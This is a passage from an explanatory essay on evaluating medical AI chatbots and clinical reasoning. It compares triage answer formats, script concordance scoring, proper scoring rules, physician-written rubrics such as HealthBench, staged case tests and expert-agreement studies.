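|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, without exam instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time the models did worse with free-text answers. Even when they followed the original exam instructions, they under-triaged far fewer emergencies than ChatGPT Health had. When they answered patient-style messages freely, their under-triage rate rose to almost exactly the 52% that the critics had set out to explain.

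In free text, every under-triaged emergency counted as a C, the level for waiting a day or two, although the models hadn't told these patients to wait that long. In the DKA case without lab results, they typically told the patient to check his glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The four-level scale has no option for same-day care, which falls between C and D. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the answers under instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies, so they often scored such advice as C. When the tested models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D all 12 times.

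Fraile Navarro and colleagues infer that much of the under-triage rate comes from the scoring. That is plausible, but as they acknowledge, the letters and the prose came from separate runs, so the models may also have recommended different things. The original format, in which the model writes an explanation and then a letter, could be used to separate the two effects. Judges could read the explanation with the letter hidden and choose a triage level themselves. Any mismatch between their choice and the model's letter would then come from turning one piece of advice into a letter.

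Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, examined the internal activity of three small open models to find the source of the format effect. Free text raised accuracy by 17 points in the smallest, Gemma 3 4B, but lowered it by 10 points in Gemma 3 12B. A simple classifier could tell almost perfectly whether a case was an emergency from a model's internal activity while the model read the vignette, whichever answer format followed. That signal was weaker when the model answered, and in Qwen3-8B it had disappeared. A wrong multiple-choice answer therefore doesn't prove that a model failed to detect the emergency, although the classifier can't show that the model used the information.

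### What the critique leaves open

The critics never tested ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region. The product ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, so its higher under-triage rate under the original instructions may be due to a weaker model.

Their choice of vignettes also made the comparison easier. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged only one of the four emergency vignettes they used, and they treat that result as the counterpart to their 16.7%. But the symptoms-only asthma vignette in that set was the only one of 16 versions that ChatGPT Health had sent to the emergency room. They also left out the versions that included other people's opinions, and those opinions could matter a lot. In their first experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 sent the symptoms-only DKA patient to the emergency room in all eight versions without such an opinion, but in only one of the eight versions that included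 one.

The two sides also disagree about how urgently the patients needed care. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that no experienced clinician would delay care for these patients. The physician who checked the critics' data, a coauthor with emergency experience, didn't think D was the only defensible answer for someone with asthma who could still speak in full sentences. The asthma case accounts for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 errors. If the original physicians had accepted either C or D for it, DKA would have been the only clear emergency, with an under-triage rate of 5 in 32, or 16%. One physician's doubts aren't enough to overrule three others, but a panel of 15 independent emergency doctors could show whether D is the only defensible answer.

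None of this shows that current chatbots are safe for triage. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which reports results for newer models on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. A few replies contained no explicit recommendation.

### Questions and conditional advice

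In the critics' second experiment, about 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question, neither of which is possible when the answer is a single letter. Both figures are approximate because they come from keyword counts. The original format let ChatGPT Health express doubt through a confidence score, but the score was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 79% for right answers and 76% for wrong ones, and even that difference disappeared when Ramaswamy and colleagues compared answers to the same vignette.

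SCTs and SJTs have the same restriction, but an SCT can test part of what a single letter leaves out. A model that tells the diabetic man to go to the emergency room if his ketones are high is stating how a new finding would change the plan. An SCT could test this by proposing that he wait until tomorrow, then adding that his ketones are high and asking how this affects the plan. The model would rate waiting −2. But the item supplies the ketone result, so the model never has to ask for it, and no point on the scale lets it say that it needs more information. An SJT could include "ask about his ketones" as an option, but this would give the idea to a model that hadn't thought of it.

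Free text avoids these problems, but it is harder to score. The two judges, which were also among the six models tested, disagreed on 11.5% of the patient-style answers, which is a large share given that the formats differed in accuracy by only three to six points. The physician relabeled 24 answers, mostly difficult ones, and matched both judges on only four of the 23 usable labels. When the physician reviewed 15 disputed answers again, they agreed with at least one judge every time about what the model had actually recommended, and most of the remaining disagreement was about what it should have recommended.

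Conditional advice isn't always good, either. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 told the user to sit down, listed more than a dozen reasons to call 911, went through common causes and finally asked questions. A dizzy person could easily miss those questions. Hua and colleagues think the right response is to ask for the missing information, with a brief safety warning.

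In their benchmark, the correct action can be asking for more information, self-care, nonurgent care or urgent care. The patient's story arrives in up to three stages, and the correct action can change at each one. When asking was correct, 11 models told to be brief, safe and action-oriented asked only 33.5% of the time. The benchmark includes asking as an option, which a fixed scale leaves out, but another model still has to reduce each reply to one label. The patient's next message is also written in advance, so it may not answer what the model asked.

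### Conversations with people

Fraile Navarro and colleagues want tests in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted answers. Other researchers use language models to play the patients. In *SIM-UT* (2026), for example, a simulated user of a respiratory screening chatbot in India describes their medicines only vaguely.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) instead studied real people, asking 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine themselves in medical scenarios. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually an internet search. Each person then named the conditions they suspected and chose one of five courses of action, from staying home to calling an ambulance.

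When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 95% of the time. In conversation with participants, the models named one only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because participants left out important details. Participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of their own answers, which was worse than the control group. They chose the right course of action less than 45% of the time, about as often as the control group, compared with 56% for the models alone.

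MedQA scores on matching topics barely predicted these results. Simulated patients did better than real participants, and the two groups' results correlated only weakly, which is a reason for caution about tests like *SIM-UT*.

Bean and colleagues also used a fixed scale, but participants answered on it after talking to the chatbot. The chatbot could ask questions, give conditional advice and explain its uncertainty, and nobody had to convert its prose into a letter on the scale. The score therefore depended on whether the advice led to a good decision. However, the participants weren't actually ill and might have paid closer attention if they had been. The models are also old. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it had since addressed some of the problems in the version of ChatGPT that the study used.

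## One ambiguous case scored by four methods

In the triage experiments, chatbots' measured accuracy changed with the answer format and the marking. Scoring rules can have just as large an effect on a single script concordance question. In one such question, the 15 panel members judged whether a history of hypertension made transient ischemic attacks (TIAs) more likely in the 58-year-old woman with vertigo attacks. One answered −1, three 0, nine +1 and two +2.

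Imagine three models that answer the same question:

- The majority model is certain of +1, the panel's most common answer.
- The spread model gives 7% to −1, 20% to 0, 60% to +1 and 13% to +2, just as the panel's votes divided. If it has to name one answer, it names +1.
- The extreme model is certain of +2.

| Method | Majority model | Spread model | Extreme model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single correct answer (+1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
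| Aggregate scoring | 1 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Brier score against the panel's votes (lower is better) | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| Written rubric | 0.33 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

### Why one rating can't show confidence

The first two methods give the majority model and the spread model the same score, although one is certain and the other gives 40% to other answers. For aggregate scoring, this follows from the formula. Let n(k) be the number of panel members who chose answer k, and n(max) the number who chose the most common answer. If a model picks answer k with probability r(k), then

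expected credit = Σ r(k) × n(k) / n(max)

The fraction n(k) / n(max) is 1 for the most common answer and less than 1 for every other. The probabilities r(k) add up to 1, so the model's expected score is 1 only if it always gives the most common answer. If the spread model reflected its uncertainty by drawing an answer at random from its own probabilities, it would average 0.70.

A model answers without seeing the votes, but the same incentive applies. With rare exceptions, it does best by giving the answer it predicts the panel will choose most often. It writes +1 whether it predicts that 35% or 95% of the members will choose that answer, so the rating shows which answer the model ranks first but not how far ahead that answer is. A thousand ratings would show how often the model's first choice matches the panel's, but they would still include no stated confidence to compare with that frequency.

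The formula can also reward a model for writing something it doesn't believe. Suppose a model has good evidence that, among patients with this kind of vertigo, hypertension is equally common in those with and without TIAs, so 0 is correct. If it also correctly expects the panel to favor +1, it gets a full point for writing +1 but only a third of a point for writing 0.

### Probabilities for all five answers

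An examiner could instead ask for a probability for each of the five answers and apply a proper scoring rule. To calculate the Brier score against one panel member, count that member's answer as 1 and the other four as 0, then add up the five squared differences from the model's probabilities. (With five differences to add, the score runs from 0 to 2.) Averaged over the whole panel, it splits into two parts:

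Brier score = Σ (p(k) − f(k))² + (1 − Σ f(k)²)

Here p(k) is the model's probability for answer k, and f(k) is the share of the panel that chose it. The second part depends only on how much the panel disagrees and is 0.58 for this question. The model can affect only the first part, which is zero when every probability equals the panel's share. The spread model therefore gets the best possible score. The majority model's certainty adds 0.22, and the extreme model's adds 1.16.

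Under this rule, a model gains nothing by moving its answer toward the middle of the scale. But on this question, a model that had no idea and gave 20% to every answer would also get a Brier score of 0.80, the same as the majority model, which was certain of the most common answer.

The Brier score also ignores the order of the scale. A model certain of −2 would score 2.00, not much worse than the extreme model's 1.73, although it has the direction backward. The ranked probability score, another proper rule, deals with both problems by comparing running totals, such as the probability of −2, of −1 or lower, and of 0 or lower. On this score (lower is again better), the spread model gets 0.37, the majority model 0.47, the model with 20% on every answer 0.64, the extreme model 1.20, and the model certain of −2 2.80. A logarithmic score would also be proper, but it gives an infinitely bad result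 to any model that puts 0% on an answer any panel member chose.

Anyone who has the vote counts for an existing SCT could use this variant on a language model without recruiting a new panel. They would need to ask the model how many of 15 doctors would choose each answer, not how likely each answer is to be correct. The majority model might give +1 a 100% chance of being correct and still predict that six doctors would choose other answers. If the examiner scores it against the votes, it should report that spread.

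The probabilities that a model internally assigns to its next word describe what it is likely to write. Researchers could use them instead of asking the question, and they predicted right answers fairly well on licensing-exam questions. But as the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* puts it, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability".

### Votes and outcomes

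With enough questions, an examiner could check a model's calibration against the panel, for example by seeing whether panel members choose the answers it gives a 20% probability 20% of the time. But the model is then predicting doctors' votes, and a model that predicts them perfectly will also reproduce the doctors' mistakes.

If the woman with chest pain and a positive stress test has a true ischemia probability of 5%, a model that repeats the median practitioner's estimate of 70% has an expected yes-or-no Brier score of 0.47 when scored against such patients' outcomes. That is much worse than the 0.05 expected for a model that answers 5%.

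To test whether a model is calibrated to events, the examiner has to ask it for the probability of an event. A model might put the probability of TIAs at 20% before it learns about the hypertension and 25% after, which implies a likelihood ratio of 1.33. Whether 25% is right depends on what share of such women have had TIAs. Even if researchers followed 100 of them, they would know that share only to within eight or nine percentage points.

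Published figures can replace the follow-up when other researchers have already counted outcomes. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues used such figures in one of the six experiments in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, April 2026). They gave o1-preview the five scenarios from the survey of 553 practitioners and compared its probabilities with reference values from the literature. According to the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), they ran each scenario 100 times and measured the average absolute error. Absolute error encourages exaggerated probabilities when the target is a yes-or-no outcome, but not when the target is itself a probability.

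Overall, o1-preview did slightly better than GPT-4, and both models' estimates varied much less than the practitioners'. On the chest-pain case, o1-preview's estimates after the stress test were much better than those of GPT-4 or the practitioners. Yet o1-preview had scored below GPT-4o on SCT-Bench. One scenario is weaker evidence than SCT-Bench's 750 questions, but in this case a panel of typical doctors could easily have marked down the better estimate.

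*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, an earlier comparison on five cases, reported weaker results for the model it tested. The model beat clinicians before testing and after a negative result in every case, but it did less well after positive results. In one case, the question referred to a urinary tract infection, although the patient had bacteria in the urine without symptoms. Some clinicians noticed the error, but the model missed it, probably because it relied on the diagnosis in the question. SCT questions also name a diagnosis, so a model may rely on their wording too.

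### A written rubric

A rubric is a list of things that a free-text reply should or shouldn't contain, with points for each. This one is invented for the hypertension question:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that hypertension makes TIAs more likely | +5 |
| Explains that hypertension alone is weak evidence | +4 |
| Asks about slurred speech, double vision or weakness during the attacks | +6 |
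| Presents TIAs as established or nearly certain | −8 |

The score is the net points divided by the 15 positive points available. Suppose the majority model writes only that hypertension makes TIAs more likely. It earns 5 points, or 0.33. The spread model adds that the finding is weak and that some doctors would ignore it, so it earns 9 points in total, or 0.60. The extreme model writes that TIAs are almost certain, so it earns 5 points, loses 8 and scores −0.20.

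None of the three models asked about other symptoms, which was the criterion worth the most points. A rating from −2 to +2 could not have expressed that question. But the scores also depend on how many points the writer assigned to each criterion. If the penalty for false certainty were 2 instead of 8, the extreme model would score 0.20, not far below the majority model.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this method to 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for it, about ten per conversation, according to the summary in *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-4.1 checks which ones a reply meets. One of HealthBench's seven themes is how models respond under uncertainty.

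Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, examined 60,896 judgments by physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. For some cases, HealthBench also has labels from a separate group decision on what kind of uncertainty the user's message involved:

| Uncertainty in the user's message | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
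|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing or unclear information | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Real medical ambiguity made no difference, which is encouraging for rubrics. A plausible explanation is that two doctors who would mark the hypertension question differently may still agree that a good reply admits doubt. Doctors seem to find it harder to agree on what a reply should do when the user has left something out. Disagreement was highest (30.0%) on criteria about seeking context and lowest (19.2%) on those about hedging.

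Some of the evidence is weak. Nearly all cases had only two graders, so there was no majority when they disagreed. The kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest was unexplained. Differences between individual physicians accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in grades, so a few harsh or lenient graders were not the main source of disagreement.

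GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (macro-F1 of 0.709, where 1 is perfect). Writing clearer criteria may not improve that agreement, since *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics made model judges agree more with each other but not more with people.

A total score can also hide a dangerous omission. Jiang and colleagues, in their review of medical benchmarks, describe a study by Ismail and colleagues in which models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the most safety-critical ones. A model could do well on the simple criteria without ever telling anyone to call an ambulance. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, therefore flag safety-critical errors separately. They haven't yet tested whether raters can use the rubric consistently.

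Averages over many conversations raise a similar problem. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than average, and that weak points included emergencies and requests for missing context.

### Long lists

Rubrics encourage long answers. A fourth imaginary model could earn all 15 points on the hypertension question by listing every cause of vertigo and every warning symptom, without showing that it knew which ones mattered.

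This may have affected the most striking result in the *Science* paper. On five management cases, o1-preview earned a median of 89% of the rubric points, compared with 34% for physicians using ordinary resources such as internet searches. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a Substack letter by allenlimd, argues that this 55-point gap "cannot be cleanly attributed to model superiority over physicians." A busy doctor may write down only the main steps of a plan and lose points for omitting steps that seemed obvious. Still, GPT-4 can also write long lists, and it got only 42%. Unless o1-preview's replies were much longer than GPT-4's, the difference between their scores must come largely from content.

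A long list of diagnoses is less of an advantage in the emergency room experiment, because the researchers cut every list to five. OpenAI's o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians each suggested diagnoses for 76 real patients, using the written record at three points in each patient's care. Two other physicians first settled each patient's final diagnosis by reading the whole record, including follow-up visits. They then graded the lists against that diagnosis without knowing which lists came from a model.

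| Exact or very close diagnosis on the list | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to the hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The answer key uses the patients' eventual diagnoses rather than a panel's guesses at triage, so this experiment is the best evidence of the six that a model can outdo doctors when information is scarce. But nobody stated a probability, so the experiment can't measure calibration. It also tested second opinions rather than live decisions, as Gustavo Carneiro points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Wei Xing adds there that the study has no analysis of which patients the model got wrong.

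In the other experiments, o1-preview's advantage wasn't always clear. It named a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly more than the physicians named. On six older diagnostic cases, it scored 97% to the physicians' 74%, but with so few cases the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The preprint called the model's performance superhuman, but the published version dropped the word.

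### Cases in stages

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, reached a much gloomier conclusion in the same month. They object that language models generate HealthBench's test cases and rubrics, but physicians in fact wrote the rubrics. They instead gave 21 models 29 published cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They presented each case in stages, with questions about possible diagnoses, tests, the final diagnosis and treatment.

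The models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham's press release *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. Their failure rate often exceeded 80% on the earlier question of which diagnoses to consider. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early, while clinicians keep several possibilities open.

The scoring makes that failure rate hard to interpret. Each question asked for all the options that apply, and an answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each of them correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It gets the whole list right with probability

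0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

and fails 80% of the time. A model that lists one diagnosis too many fails in the same way as one that settles on a single diagnosis, so the rate doesn't show that models commit too early. On the study's separate accuracy measure, which apparently gives partial credit, the models did only about 21 percentage points worse on possible diagnoses than on final ones. That is still a real weakness, but a much smaller one than a failure rate above 80% suggests.

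The study's summary score, PrIME-LLM, has a similar quirk. Rao and colleagues plot a model's accuracy in the five domains (the four kinds of question and a miscellaneous group) on a five-pointed chart and calculate how much of the chart the resulting shape fills:

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, while accuracy ranged only from 0.81 to 0.90. This wider range is the reported evidence that PrIME-LLM separates models better than accuracy does, but most of the extra separation seems to come from the arithmetic. A model with equal accuracy in all five domains gets a PrIME-LLM score equal to its accuracy squared, and squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81. The two measures ranked the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98).

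Rao and colleagues also switched off optional reasoning settings and didn't test any clinicians. Their results are therefore compatible with those in *Science*, where a model listed the right diagnosis more often than two physicians did. The models Rao's team tested rarely reproduced a manual's complete list, but nobody knows how often physicians would have.

### When a different answer is a harmful one

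Every scoring key based on experts' answers marks down answers that differ from theirs. Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan (2026), in *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, scored disagreement with experts separately from safety. They wrote 40 scenarios in Turkish about patients choosing between clear aligners and braces, and submitted each once to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini in May 2026. Three orthodontists chose the best advice for each scenario from five options, which included examining the patient before deciding. Two other orthodontists, who didn't know those choices, coded the chatbots' replies for treatment direction and safety.

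| | Safety concern | No safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the expert majority | 7 | 85 |
| Departed from the expert majority | 49 | 19 |

Departing from the majority was a strong warning sign, since 72% of the answers that did so raised a safety concern, compared with 8% of the answers that matched. Yet 19 departures raised none. For example, a chatbot that recommends an examination when the experts would accept either treatment departs from them only by being cautious. An answer can also match the experts and still be too definite. Four of ChatGPT's six safety concerns were in answers that matched.

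The experts often disagreed with each other too. They were unanimous on only 17 scenarios and split two to one on the other 23. Those 23 scenarios accounted for 54 of the 68 departures, and the published match rates imply that 28 of those 54 answers matched the outvoted orthodontist's choice. The safety coders raised concerns about all but 19 of the 68 departures, so they must have raised concerns about at least nine answers that one of the three experts had endorsed. Either that expert's choice was unsafe, the wording of the chatbot's reply was unsafe, or the coders were siding with the majority view in their profession.

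Aggregate scoring would give half a point for agreeing with the outvoted expert. That raises every chatbot's score without changing the order:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choice as the key | 82.5% | 67.5% | 42.5% | 37.5% |
| Aggregate scoring | 90% | 76% | 54% | 45% |
| Outvoted expert's choice as the key | 57.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 42.5% |

The last row is scored as if the outvoted expert was right every time, which is a severe test. Under that assumption, the differences between the chatbots were no longer significant. They remained significant on the 17 unanimous scenarios, where ChatGPT matched the experts every time and Gemini matched them 11 times.

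How a model's answers differ from the experts' is more informative than how often they differ. In 19 scenarios, the experts wanted an examination or a specialist's evaluation before any choice of treatment. Copilot recommended neither in 17 of these scenarios, Gemini in 16, Claude in six and ChatGPT in two. An unneeded examination takes some of the patient's time, while the wrong appliance could lead to months of unsuitable treatment, but a key that counts only matches penalizes both errors equally. A safety code is still an opinion about possible harm, and because the scenarios were fictional, there are no patient outcomes to show who was right.

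### The formats side by side

The costs in the table include creating the test. Reusing an existing test is much cheaper, but its questions are more likely to be in the models' training data.

| Format | What it measures | What the key rests on | How a model can exploit it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer benchmark | Knowledge, and picking the intended option | The question writer's judgment | Eliminating options, memorizing published questions | Little, since software can mark it |
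| SCT with aggregate scoring | Agreement with experts on the direction and rough size of an update | Votes of about 15 experts | Predicting the panel, avoiding the ends of the scale | About 1,100 expert answers for 75 questions |
| SCT with a probability for each answer | How well the model predicts the panel's disagreement | The same votes | Repeating a typical spread on every question, for a middling score | The same panel, with longer answers from the model |
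| Probability of a diagnosis, with a proper scoring rule | Calibration and discrimination | Patients' outcomes, or published frequencies | Hard to exploit, apart from memorizing published figures | Following hundreds of patients, unless others have done so |
| SJT | Knowledge of what experts recommend | Expert ratings, a theory, or job performance | Choosing what sounds like standard advice, giving flat ratings | Collecting real incidents and recruiting experts |
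| Written rubric | Whether a reply contains what experts want and avoids what they don't | Experts' criteria and points, and a judge's reading of the reply | Long replies that cover everything | About ten criteria per conversation, plus checks on the judge |
| Staged cases | Performance at each step of a case | A manual's answers, or the final diagnosis in the record | Memorizing published cases, or listing many diagnoses where extra ones cost nothing | Long cases, and often marking by hand |
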